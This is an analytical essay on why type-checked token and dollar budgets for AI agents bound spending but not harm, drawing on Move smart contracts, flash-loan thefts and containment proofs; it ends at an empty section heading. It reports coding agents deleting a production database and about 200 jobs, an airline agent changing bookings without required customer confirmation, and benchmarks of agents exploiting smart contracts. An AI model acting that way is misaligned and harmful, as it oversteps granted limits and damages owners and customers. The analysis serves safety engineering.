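# Why additive resource accounting misses non-additive harms from AI actions

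## What a type-checked budget guarantees and what it leaves open

A type-checked budget is a limit on total consumption that a programming language enforces by rejecting programs that copy, reuse or forge the allowance. The allowance can cover money, computing time, network requests or access to files. The technique comes from programming language theory, and several authors have recently proposed it for AI agents, which are AI systems that can make payments, send messages and run code as well as answer questions. It appeals partly because limiting what an agent can spend seems to limit the damage it can do. Whether it does depends on how harm relates to spending, and a type checker has no information about that relationship.

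An agent that books business trips might hold an allowance of 100 dollars. In most programming languages, the allowance would be a number in memory that any part of the program could read. One part reads 100 and pays 95 for a hotel. At the same moment, another part also reads 100 and pays 95 for a train ticket. The agent has spent 190 dollars, even though each payment looked affordable when it went through.

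A type system can rule this out before the program starts. A type is a label on a value that fixes what the program may do with it, and a type checker is a tool that reads the program in advance and rejects it if any line breaks the rules. An *affine* type allows at most one use of a value. A *linear* type demands exactly one. With an affine budget, the travel program might look like this:

```
wallet        = budget(100)         // only trusted code may do this
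(hotel, rest) = split(wallet, 60)   // uses up wallet
pay(hotel)
pay(wallet)                         // error: wallet no longer exists
```

The second line splits the allowance into 60 dollars for the hotel and 40 for everything else, which counts as the one permitted use of `wallet`. The last line uses `wallet` again, so the type checker rejects the whole program and no money moves. Copying the wallet also fails, because it would use the original twice. If a payment leaves change, the program gets it back as a new budget, and the old balance is gone.

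Neither affine nor linear types prevent a program from forging a budget by writing `budget(1000000)`, so the language must also reserve that operation for trusted code. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a library for the programming language Rust, does this by keeping the operation private. Khan chose affine types over linear ones because an agent that loses track of part of its allowance has only underspent, which doesn't exceed any cap.

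### How charges add up

An action's *charge* is the amount it takes from the budget, and the *cap*, B, is the largest total the budget allows. To determine before a run whether a program stays within the cap, the checker needs rules for combining charges. *Resource-Bounded Type Theory* (Mannucci and Thuro, 2025) gives these rules. If the program does one thing and then another, their charges add. If it does one or the other depending on a condition, the larger charge counts, because nobody knows beforehand which one will run.

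Suppose the travel agent buys a ticket for 40 dollars and then books either a hotel for 50 or a hostel for 25. The rules compute a bound of 40 + max(50, 25) = 90. Mannucci and Thuro distinguish this bound from the budget, which is 100, and from the actual cost of a run, which is 65 if the agent picks the hostel. The aim is that in every run the actual cost is at most the bound, and the bound is at most the budget.

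Their rules do undercount in one situation, when a program passes a procedure to another procedure that calls it repeatedly. If the first procedure costs 10 dollars and the second calls it twice, the rules count the 10 dollars once, when the program passes the procedure, but the run costs 20. *Graded types* fix this by multiplying as well as adding. A graded type carries a usage label, such as the number of times a program may use the value. In *Don't exhaust, don't waste* (Bianchini, Dagnino and colleagues, 2025), a procedure that uses its input twice doubles the resources that the program must set aside to supply that input. A program can draw an amount r from a stock s only if some remainder s′ satisfies r + s′ ≤ s. Otherwise, the computation halts.

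The same two rules, sum for sequences and maximum for branches, also work for ordinary programs with loops and recursion. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) attaches to each program a certificate of its resource use. It provides a strong guarantee by proving, in the proof-checking language Lean 4, that any certificate that passes the check bounds the program's resource use in every execution.

An agent may also give part of its allowance to a helper. The parts must never add up to more than the original, so something has to check amounts, not just the number of uses. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library that tracks agents' budgets while the agents run, subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 that gave its helper −50 would have ended up with 150. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Linear Logic for Delegation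 Risk Budgets*, a survey that proposes linear types for rationing AI risk, sketches a split operation whose type specifies only that one risk budget goes in and two come out. A faulty split that turned one budget of 100 into two budgets of 100 would have the same type.

With sound rules for sequences, branches and splits, the guarantee is short. If the charges in a run are c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

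*Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) gives the reason in terms of "potential", a stock of credit that the program starts with. If each step uses no more than the drop in credit, and the credit never falls below zero, then total use is at most the initial credit. This is because the drops add up to the initial credit minus whatever is left, which is never negative. In type systems that build on this method, a successful check certifies that the available resources suffice for the run, as Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *Two-Sided Amortized Resource Analysis*. For AI agents, how much an action uses is often unknown until the agent acts. The types then protect only the ledger, and a subtraction at run time enforces the limit, as in Khan's library.

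### Where the idea comes from and why it appeals

The logician Jean-Yves Girard (1987) supplied the foundation, linear logic. Ordinary logic lets a reasoner use an assumption as often as needed (contraction) or ignore it (weakening). Linear logic removes both permissions, on the principle that "it costs something to make a deduction". *A taste of linear logic* (Wadler, 1993) explains the idea plainly. A proved theorem can be used again, but a cake can be eaten only once, so in a linear type system a program that eats a cake and still has it contains a type error. Linear types drop both permissions, while affine types drop only contraction, so a program with affine types may still discard a value.

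Graded types generalise this from "once" to any system of labels a designer defines, together with a rule for combining them. The rule need not be addition. Bianchini and colleagues also treat privacy levels as labels. A variable that a program uses once as private and once as public counts as public overall, while a hundred private uses leave it private. Sets of permissions can serve as labels too. A budget, which treats the thing under control as a quantity that adds, is therefore one choice among many, and type theory does not require it.

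A type-checked budget is appealing for AI agents mostly because it requires no assumptions about the AI. Nobody can type-check a language model, as Sikaroudi points out, but they can type-check the software between the model and the world, and any code the model writes. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) argue for putting guarantees there. They represent the AI as a procedure that may return any action, and prove that the surrounding software allows only actions that comply with a stated policy. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's training, intentions or intelligence. They compare this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity when the active controls fail. A spending cap suits this approach very well because a gate can enforce it using only the charge for the proposed action and the balance.

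*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program will ever perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. No rulebook whose approvals rest on machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program and no unsafe ones. One of the paper's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. If the rule covers only a program's first T steps, the gatekeeper can judge every program correctly, though for some programs the check takes about as long as running them for T steps. A budget imposes such a limit. If every step costs at least one cent, $100 buys at most 10,000 steps.

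That is a real advantage, but it concerns what a gatekeeper can verify. An agent can do a great deal in 10,000 steps.

### From spending to harm

*Linear Types for Agent Safety*, a blog post Roberg wrote with the AI model Claude, conflates limits on what an agent uses with limits on what follows from that use. It begins with the fair claim that an agent with a budget of 5,000 compute units cannot exceed 5,000 compute units, but ends by calling an agent with the right type signature "safe by construction". Roberg's agents also carry tokens for file access and the like, but these too limit only what the agent uses. *Agent libOS* (2026), the design of a runtime system for AI agents, is more careful. Its budget limits how much otherwise permissible work may run, and "does not authorize that work".

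A safety claim needs two premises. Write S for the total of the charges and H for the total harm.

1. Spending stays within the cap: S ≤ B.
2. Harm stays within a known function of spending: H ≤ g(S), where g never falls as spending rises.

Suppose the agent spends at most B, and the harm H it causes is at most g(total spent). Together these premises give H ≤ g(B). The function g is the *bounding function*, which gives the most harm that any given total can cause. The type checker proves the first premise but does not help establish the second, which is a claim about hospitals, markets, computer networks or whatever else the agent affects. Some g always exists, because one can define g(B) as the most harm anybody could do with B dollars. The second premise is useful only if somebody knows g and g(B) is small enough to accept.

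What g can look like depends on how the harms of separate actions combine. Five terms help here.

- Harm is *additive* if a sequence of actions does exactly as much harm as the sum of what each would do singly. Two mistaken bookings that waste 30 and 20 dollars waste 50 together.
- Harm is *superadditive* if the combination does more than that sum. Cutting a clinic's mains power for a night costs the clinic 200 dollars, because a generator takes over. Cancelling the generator's fuel delivery also costs 200 dollars. Doing both closes the wards and costs 50,000.
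- Harm is *subadditive* if the combination does less than the sum. Cancelling the venue ruins an event worth 1,000 dollars, and so does cancelling the caterer. Cancelling both still loses 1,000 dollars, not 2,000.
- *Threshold harm* is absent below a certain amount of some input and severe above it. A booking site copes with nine simultaneous requests and crashes at ten, losing 10,000 dollars in orders.
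- *Leverage* is a large effect from a small charge. A command that costs one cent to run deletes a customer database that costs 40,000 dollars to rebuild.

Additive harm is the comfortable case. Suppose that no action does harm of more than k times its charge. Then, writing hᵢ for the harm of the i-th action,

H = h₁ + … + hₙ ≤ k(c₁ + … + cₙ) ≤ kB.

With k = 2 and a cap of 100 dollars, the agent can do at most 200 dollars' worth of damage. The bounding function is a straight line, and whoever sets the cap can choose the worst case by choosing B. Subadditive harm obeys the same inequality, since the first equals sign merely becomes "less than". (Dall'Olio observes the same thing about costs: the upper bounds hold for every measure of cost on which a sequence costs at most the sum of its parts.)

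The argument fails at its first step when harm is superadditive. Suppose each of the two clinic cancellations is charged at one dollar. Each alone does 200 dollars of harm, so k = 200, and a cap of two dollars appears to limit the harm to 400 dollars. But the agent can make both cancellations within the cap and do 50,000 dollars of harm. Each charge was correct on its own, so a better type checker would not have helped.

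A budget can also bound harm that isn't additive. Harm to the booking site isn't, since one request does nothing and ten bring the site down. Yet a cap of nine requests prevents the crash, as long as no other traffic reaches the site. The bounding function is zero for any total below ten, which makes a threshold in one way easier to manage than harm that rises steadily, where even a small total does some damage. Whoever sets the cap must know where the threshold lies and that nobody else is adding to the same total.

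The latter condition can easily fail. Suppose two agents each have a cap of five requests. For each agent alone, g(5) = 0, and each type check is correct. But if both send all their requests at the same moment, ten arrive and the site crashes. This can happen even if the agents don't know of each other. Charges add across agents, 5 + 5 = 10, but the bounds on harm do not, because g(5) + g(5) is zero and g(10) is 10,000 dollars. A single agent whose cap renews every day can cause the same problem if it can store what it buys, since buying five units on Monday and five on Tuesday gives it ten.

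A shared parent budget is part of the remedy. If one budget of nine covers both agents, the splitting rule keeps the combined total for the agents and any helpers they create at nine or less. *Agent libOS* does this by applying each charge to the process that acts and to every process above it. This works within one system, but two agents that belong to different companies have no shared parent budget, so somebody would have to set and enforce a cap on the pair from outside.

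So the second premise can hold without additivity, and it can fail in three ways. One is that harm may depend on the combination of actions, as at the clinic, where a harm value assigned to each cancellation separately doesn't capture the harm of the two together. This problem arises most directly with pieces of information and access rights.

Harm may also be out of proportion to the charge. The one-cent deletion makes k equal to 4,000,000, so a cap of 100 dollars guarantees only that additive harm will not exceed 400 million dollars. This bound is true but too high to protect anybody, and lowering the cap until it did would leave the agent with almost no budget.

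Harm may also come through something the budget doesn't charge for. Moon and Varshney's guarantee assumes what they call effect exclusivity, that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface being verified. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether what the agent writes is true. If the travel agent is charged for bookings but not for messages, then a message that persuades an accountant to wire 50,000 dollars to the wrong account has a charge of zero, and the loss exceeds k times the charge for every k.

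## Token and dollar budgets in AI agents

An agent's own running costs are the easiest to budget. Language model providers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, so every call an agent makes to a model adds to its owner's bill. An agent stuck in a loop keeps adding to the bill until somebody notices.

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for building agents and found 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. The largest loss was about 2,150 dollars. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent 235 dollars in four days. Khan also gathered 47 related reports, such as requests for a missing spending cap. Across all 110 reports, the most common cause was an agent that kept retrying a failing step (27 cases). In 11 cases, an agent handed work to several helpers that collectively overspent. These counts are rough because two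 people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs in independent projects, but not how common it is.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with two agents in a research system that asked each other for clarification for eleven days, leaving the team that ran them with a bill of 47,000 dollars. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the story comes from GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such accidents. The weekly costs in that account are 127, 891, 6,240 and 18,400 dollars, which add up to only about 25,700, so the 47,000 figure should be treated with some caution. Either way, a cap of 500 dollars a week would have stopped the agents in the second week.

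### What the compiler does and what arithmetic does

Khan's Rust library combines affine budgets with ordinary arithmetic. Before each call to a model, the library estimates the most the call could cost and subtracts that amount from the balance. If the balance is too small, it refuses the call. Afterwards it refunds whatever the call didn't use. If rᵢ is the amount reserved for call i and cᵢ its actual cost, the aim is

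c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ B.

The subtraction enforces the right-hand inequality while the agent runs, and the left-hand one holds if the estimates are high enough. The compiler, which translates the program and checks its types, prevents the rest of the program from bypassing the subtraction by copying or reusing the budget, but it doesn't prove either inequality.

Reserving money before the call makes a practical difference. Khan ran an agent with a retry loop under a two-cent cap, and each of five existing set-ups exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three limit the number of steps rather than the cost, and the other two add up the cost only after a call returns. Khan's library never exceeded the cap, but neither did a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates, so the affine types don't improve the outcome for a single agent.

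Token and dollar budgets start to matter when an agent delegates. Khan tested this with three helpers that start at the same time and share a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each helper's call costs 23 units. In the careless version, a helper checks the balance, makes its call and only then records the cost. While the first helper waits for its answer, the other two read the same balance of 60 and make their calls too, so together they spend 69 units.

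Khan compared this with three stricter designs. Two of them use a shared counter with a *lock*, which makes the helpers take turns, and each helper reserves 31 units before it calls. The third splits the budget into separate affine budgets, and Khan ran it at two sizes.

| Design | Budget | Helpers that ran | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 30 of 30 |
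| Shared counter with lock (Python) | 60 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate affine budgets (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate affine budgets (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 0 of 30 |

When a total of 60 units is split into separate budgets for three helpers, each gets 20, less than the 31 it must reserve, so none of them does any work. With a total of 100, each gets 33 and all three finish. Khan set the model to answer almost identically every time, so the 30 out of 30 result is evidence of how the failure happens, but not of how often it would happen in practice.

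A correctly locked counter is as safe as the affine version, but the programmer has to remember the lock. Khan also translated the careless version into Rust in three ways, using affine budgets, and the compiler rejected all three. Having the compiler catch these mistakes is an advantage in a large program that many people edit, though a narrower one than a guarantee about cost.

An early version of Sikaroudi's Concordat accepted negative amounts when splitting a parent's budget and let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both bugs in the next release. An affine check would not have caught the negative amounts, because a split that includes one still uses the parent's budget exactly once. Khan's library avoids this bug by storing balances as whole numbers that cannot be negative.

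### What the cap depends on

The left-hand inequality depends on the model provider respecting the limit on answer length, reporting usage truthfully and keeping its prices steady during the session. It also depends on the input estimate being high enough. Khan's default estimator sets aside four to six times what calls actually cost.

Khan simulated a provider that reports only half of the true cost. Spending went over the cap in 666 of 1,000 sessions, by 14% on average. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. The library can't detect this because it receives only the reported numbers. Checking them against the real bill after every third call cut the average overshoot in the second case to 23%.

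Reasoning models violate another of the assumptions. They generate hidden text before they answer, and the provider bills for it. The hidden tokens can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible ones, and the limit on the answer's length doesn't cover them. Khan therefore excludes reasoning models from the guarantee and recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control, with the library as a second layer.

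Ye and Tan enforce their contracts only while the agents run. Each contract gives an agent a budget, a deadline, a list of permitted tools and a definition of success. An agent that delegates work to other agents issues them contracts, whose budgets must not total more than its own. In 50 trials with three agents sharing 100,000 tokens, the allocations never broke this rule, but one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the system halted it. The rule limits allocations, and the system can measure a call's token use only after the call returns, so it can block the next call but not shorten the current one.

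Such caps can also reduce performance. On 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them, but solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%. With a sample this small, the difference in solve rates could be due to chance.

### Why a cap on the bill limits the harm

Despite these weaknesses, token and dollar budgets suit the problem they were designed for, which is limiting spending. The harm from each call is the money it costs, so hᵢ = cᵢ and the bounding function is g(S) = S. A cap of 100 dollars limits the loss to 100 dollars, provided that the ledger matches what the provider charges. The second premise of the safety argument, which is usually the hard one, holds here by definition.

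Providers price each call by its tokens, so combining calls doesn't raise their total cost and sometimes lowers it. Anthropic, for instance, charges a tenth of the normal input price when an agent resends text that is still in the company's cache. The harm, which here is the money spent, is then subadditive, so the sum of the calls' separate costs is still an upper bound on it.

A budget cap limits the loss even when nobody knows whether the agent is overspending because of a bug, a model error or an attacker who planted instructions on a web page to run up the victim's costs. This holds as long as the attacker can't access the code that creates budgets.

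### Cheap actions with large effects

Capping an agent's tokens or dollars doesn't cap harm that doesn't appear on the bill. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder says the agent needed only one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, as reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A token budget large enough for the agent's routine work would have allowed that request.

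An experiment by Sikaroudi suggests how little we can learn about an agent's conduct from its bill. The simulated airline customers disliked being asked to confirm things, but the airline's rules required a clear "yes" before an agent changed any booking. An ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made changes without that confirmation in 13 of 50 tasks, and in one task it created a booking the customer had never asked for. The agent's model costs for all 50 tasks came to $3.13, or about six cents per task.

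Sikaroudi's own agent made no unconfirmed changes, because Concordat hides the booking tools from the model until the customer has said yes. In this run, that agent cost 3.47 dollars, more than the agent that broke the rules, because its conversations were longer. A tighter token budget would have discouraged the extra questions without preventing the unwanted bookings.

In *Agent libOS*, the budget is one of several checks. An action goes ahead only if the process is live, the agent has permission for the resource, the action falls within the task's limits, a policy or a person has approved it, the budget covers it, and it passes through a controlled interface. A large balance therefore cannot make up for a missing permission. *Agent libOS* also acknowledges that correcting the accounts afterwards doesn't undo anything in the outside world. For example, refunding the two cents that a deletion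 cost doesn't restore the database.

### Budgeting the damage instead

Some engineers who run agents have responded by rationing dangerous actions directly. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk in which "token" means a credential that grants access, describes a cleanup agent at Anthropic that was supposed to delete unused computing jobs. Part of its filter came out empty, so the filter matched every job, and the agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds. The jobs belonged to roughly 20 engineers and included long training runs. The agent was using Malhotra's credential, which permitted all of the deletions.

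Taking away the permission to delete would have made the agent useless for cleaning up. Malhotra proposes an allowance that depends on how much the agent does, how fast, whether it can undo the result and whether anybody will notice a mistake.

To limit speed, the agent gets a fixed hourly allowance of deletions for each type of resource in each part of the system. Malhotra estimates that such a limit would have stopped the cleanup agent after a few tens of jobs. Visibility matters for an agent that manages software tests. If it wrongly switches a test back on, the test fails and everybody sees it, but if it wrongly switches one off, all the checks stay green while a bug goes out to users. So the agent may switch tests on, but only a human may switch one off.

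An agent may act alone only if it can restore the previous state itself and the damage in the meantime would be tolerable. Otherwise, a second person has to approve the action. For example, an agent acting alone can turn a new feature on and off for Anthropic's own staff, but it cannot release the feature to customers.

The limits also have to apply to the right agent. If an agent could choose the name on its requests, it could use up one allowance, change its name and receive another. This is the forgery problem again, but no type checker operates here, so a separate program labels every request with an identity that the agent can't edit.

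These allowances track harm much more closely than a token budget does, but they require somebody to judge the harm. An hourly limit caps the rate of deletions but not the total. At 20 deletions an hour, an agent that goes wrong on Friday evening and runs unnoticed for 60 hours can delete 1,200 jobs. The damage the limit allows depends on how soon somebody will check, and whoever sets the limit has to guess that. Malhotra adds alarms for unusual totals, but notes that an alarm is useless unless it reaches somebody who can respond.

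A count of deletions also treats them all alike. Deleting an abandoned test job uses as much of the allowance as deleting a month-long training run with no saved progress. The designer can put the two in different classes, but only in advance, without knowing which job a faulty filter will select. Giving the more dangerous deletion more weight requires an estimate of how much worse it is, and the budget then measures expected harm instead of resources.

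Reversibility is also hard to judge. Deleting a database looks reversible if there are backups. At PocketOS, the same request deleted the backups, which made the loss look permanent, but PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that the incident ended well after Railway intervened. An engineer classifying the request beforehand could have been wrong in either direction, and a limit of one deletion per hour would have allowed it.

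## Typed assets on blockchains and the problem of leverage

Smart contracts have tested type-checked money against real thieves for years. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a *smart contract* is a program on it that holds money and pays it out without human approval. Anyone can publish or call a contract, so a language for writing contracts has to be designed for hostile users. Move, a language first built for Facebook's digital currency project Libra, protects money with linear types. Other blockchains, including Sui and Aptos, have since adopted Move.

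### How Move accounts for coins

Contracts in Solidity, the main language of the Ethereum blockchain, usually record customers' money as a table of numbers. In *Resources*, Blackshear, Dill and colleagues (2020) show how easily this goes wrong, even in a simple bank. If the program fails to update the table after a deposit, the customer loses the money. If it updates the table twice, the customer can withdraw other people's money. A fund called the DAO lost more than 60 million dollars to a thief because its contract paid out before setting the balance to zero. The thief's program withdrew the money again before the balance changed.

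In Move, a coin is a *resource*, a value that a program can move but not copy. Moving a coin empties the place where it was. A program can't lose a coin by accident, because it can't overwrite one or end a procedure while one is still in a local variable. If a transaction fails halfway, all its changes are undone. Only the module that defines a type of coin can create or destroy coins of that type, so other modules can't forge them.

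A compiler alone could not enforce these rules, because an attacker could bypass it by writing *bytecode*, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs. As *Robust Safety for Move* (2021) explains, all Move bytecode must therefore pass a verifier before it runs. The verifier confirms that every instruction receives values of the right type and that no instruction copies an uncopyable value. It also checks that references point to memory that still exists, and that a procedure can't reach values belonging to its caller.

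Blackshear and colleagues proved a conservation law for Move's resources:

resources after = (resources before ∪ created) \ destroyed,

where only the defining module can create or destroy. The law tracks coins as objects and ignores the numbers written on them, so, as with split budgets, the module's own code has to get the amounts right. The same goes for anything a programmer builds on top. Blackshear and colleagues point out that a bank could ignore the size of each deposit and credit every customer with 7, and resource safety would not prevent it.

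### Flash loans

A blockchain transaction takes effect completely or not at all. Lenders use this to offer *flash loans*, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the whole transaction fails, including the loan. The lender runs no risk of default, so it asks for no collateral and can lend out everything it has. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, found that the largest lender, Aave, had more than a billion dollars available in September 2020. Aave's *Flash Loans* lists a fee of 0.05% for a later version of the service.

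Move's types are very good at enforcing loan repayment. Trail of Bits' *How Sui Move rethinks flash loan security* (2025) describes a receipt that comes with the loan and that the borrower can't store, copy or discard. The borrower can only get rid of it by returning it to the lender's module along with the money. Because repayment is assured, a lender on Sui can let a stranger borrow everything in a pool, as Sui's *Flash Loans* documentation confirms.

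Qin and colleagues reconstructed a theft on Ethereum from February 2020. A trader took out a flash loan of 7,500 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about 2 million dollars. The trader spent part of it on a token called sUSD, which drove up sUSD's price on two exchanges that a lending platform used to value collateral. The trader then pledged sUSD worth about 4,100 ether at the ordinary price and borrowed 6,799 ether against it. After repaying the flash loan, the trader was left with a gain of about 635,000 dollars. The transaction fee was 118.79 dollars.

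Leverage, measured as harm per dollar charged, was roughly 5,300 here if the trader's gain is used as an estimate of the harm. A budget of 120 dollars would have covered the whole operation. Charging for the sum borrowed instead would also restrict honest traders, who borrow just as much. In July 2020 another trader took a flash loan of 2.05 million dollars, bought a currency where it was slightly cheaper, sold it where it was slightly more expensive, and earned 16,182 dollars. The two loans were nearly the same size, so no sensible limit on borrowing would have blocked only the harmful one.

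### The theft from Cetus

Cetus is an exchange on Sui with contracts written in Move. Customers deposit tokens in shared pools that other people trade against, and each depositor receives a claim on part of a pool. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from these pools, according to *Inside The $223M Cetus Exploit* (MoveJay, 2025), a post-mortem for the security firm Cyfrin. The attacker moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum. Sui's validators, who run the computers that keep the ledger, froze the other $162 million or so.

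Cetus's incident report traces the theft to a flaw in an open-source library that the exchange used to calculate how many tokens a customer must deposit for a claim of a given size. A check was supposed to reject numbers too large for the calculation, but it let some through, and the required deposit then came out close to zero. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) examines a transaction in which the attacker deposited a single unit of a token for an enormous claim, then redeemed the claim for real tokens. The attacker used flash borrowing for working capital and repeated the sequence on pool after pool.

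The attacker withdrew only tokens that were already in a pool, and did pay the single unit. Nobody copied or forged a coin, so Move's guarantee held, but that guarantee never covered whether one unit was a fair price for the claim. Blackshear and colleagues had described this kind of failure five years earlier, in their example of the bank that credits everybody with 7.

The types didn't help with recovery either, since they protect a thief's coins as well as anybody else's. To recover the frozen money, the validators had to override ownership. The Sui Foundation organised a vote, and validators with 90.9% of the stake, the currency that determines voting weight, approved the plan. The plan let a designated address make one transaction from each of the attacker's two accounts without the attacker's signature. Cetus's treasury and a loan from the foundation went towards replacing the money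 that had already left the network.

### What AI agents can take, and at what cost

In a study for Anthropic in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could steal in simulation. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each, an agent received the contract's code, a simulated copy of the blockchain, and an hour to write a program that would increase its funds. Ten models together broke 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated funds. Some models' training data might have described these thefts, so the researchers also looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. On those, the three best models took a combined $4.6 million.

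To measure profit, the researchers then ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 went through all of them once for $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and found two flaws worth $3,694. That is a return of $1.06 per dollar spent, which is barely profitable.

A cap has to limit the worst case, however, and the average does not show it. Nearly all the money was spent on contracts that yielded nothing. The more valuable flaw was worth about 2,500 dollars, roughly 2,000 times the average cost of a run. A few months earlier, when there was more money to take, the same flaw would have yielded nearly 19,000 dollars, about 15,000 times the cost. Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complicated its code was. The cost of running the agent depends on how much text it processes, so it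 is almost no guide to how much money could be stolen.

Early results from 2026 were mixed. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), five agents failed in all 110 attempts to exploit 22 real incidents. Newer results supersede that one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated Anthropic's test on 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with eight attempts at each, exploited all 12 and took 35 million dollars in simulation. The paper gives no costs for these runs, but *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for a set of 200 past thefts.

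| Study | Model | Contracts or cases | Cost per run | Total cost | Simulated value taken | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-5 | 2,849 | $1.22 | $3,476 | $3,694 | 1.06 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 200 | $2.39 | $478 | $57.4 million | about 120,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | $0.37 | $74 | $44.7 million | about 600,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | $14.92 | $2,984 | $10.7 million | about 3,600 |

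The ratios in the last three rows overstate what a thief could expect to earn. Huang and colleagues told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type it was, and every contract in the set had already been robbed. A thief without those hints would pay for many fruitless searches, as happened with GPT-5. The costs also include only the models. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a million coins of the blockchain's own currency, which a real thief would have to borrow.

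Even so, the table is evidence against relying on a spending cap to prevent theft. In its last three rows, the cheapest model took over four times as much as the most expensive one, which took the least.

### Where a cap would have to sit

Suppose a company uses an agent to find and repair flaws in contracts, and wants a spending cap low enough to prevent the agent from exploiting them. Huang and colleagues report that with GPT-5.5, it costs an average of $1.30 to look for a flaw, $2.39 to exploit one and $2.31 to attempt a repair. A two-dollar cap would therefore block both the typical attack and the typical repair. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an attack costs $0.37 and a repair $0.59, so the same cap would allow more than five times the cost of an attack, and lowering it would block repairs before attacks.

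A limit on what can leave the contract works much better. In August 2024, a faulty update to the Ronin bridge, which moves money between blockchains, allowed unauthorised withdrawals. *CuEVM* (2026) reports that the first came about twelve seconds after the update and was worth $34. About 49 minutes later, somebody withdrew 3,996 ether, worth $10 million. The bridge's daily limit of 4,000 ether capped the amount that anybody could take.

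The Ronin limit works because it measures the harm directly. If S is the value that leaves a contract, the contract's customers lose at most S, so the bounding function is g(S) = S, as it was for an agent's own bill. The limit works even if nobody knows where the flaw is. But an honest customer with 5,000 ether has to wait until the next day, and a pool with a strict limit can't offer flash loans. The limit also left 10 million dollars exposed.

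That control belonged to the bridge, though, and an agent's owner can't impose one like it on other people's contracts. The owner can limit their own losses by capping what leaves their accounts. But an agent that robs an exchange brings money in, so the theft doesn't count against a budget for outgoing payments.

### Proving the missing property

Defenders of typed languages have a good reply to the Cetus case, which is that the missing property can itself be stated and proved. Let D(L) be the deposit that the exchange demands for a claim of size L, and W(L) what it pays if the customer cashes in the claim immediately, with both valued at the same prices. The exchange needs

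W(L) ≤ D(L) for every L that the program accepts.

At Cetus, for some values of L, the deposit D(L) was one unit and the withdrawal W(L) was worth a fortune. Counting resources confirms that the tokens for D(L) came in and the tokens for W(L) went out, but it doesn't compare the two amounts. To prove that W(L) never exceeds D(L), somebody has to check every step of the arithmetic, including rounding, extreme inputs and any library the program relies on.

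Move makes such a proof more valuable. Outside code can't tamper with a module's resources, so if the module's author proves that its procedures preserve a property, no caller can break it. Dedaub recommends formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about programs, for critical calculations. Human review was not enough at Cetus. In 2023 the auditing firm OtterSec found a very similar flaw in an earlier version for the Aptos blockchain. The developers added a check, but when they moved the code to Sui they introduced the faulty one, which later audits by OtterSec, MoveBit and Zellic all missed. Dedaub suspects that the library may have been outside the auditors' remit.

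Knowing which property to prove can also be hard. In November 2025 an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, another exchange, through a rounding error that had been in the code for years. Developers had a rule of thumb that rounding should always favour the exchange. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) concludes that the rule no longer catches every case, and that developers need to document and test all the relationships their code is supposed to preserve.

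Some of those relationships involve the world outside the contract. The platform that lost money in February 2020 valued collateral at the prices it received, and a proof that it followed its lending rule would not have stopped the theft. A proof that the platform was safe from such a theft would have had to assume that nobody could move those prices with borrowed money, and flash loans made that assumption false.

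The work also has to be done before a contract is published. Of the 541 thefts that Huang and colleagues catalogued, only 153 involved contracts designed to allow changes after publication. They could test agents on 94 of these, and no agent produced a working repair for more than a quarter. An owner whose agent can call any contract on a blockchain depends on thousands of strangers having done this work, and can't make up for their failure to do it by lowering the agent's budget.

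## Information that is harmless in parts and harmful together

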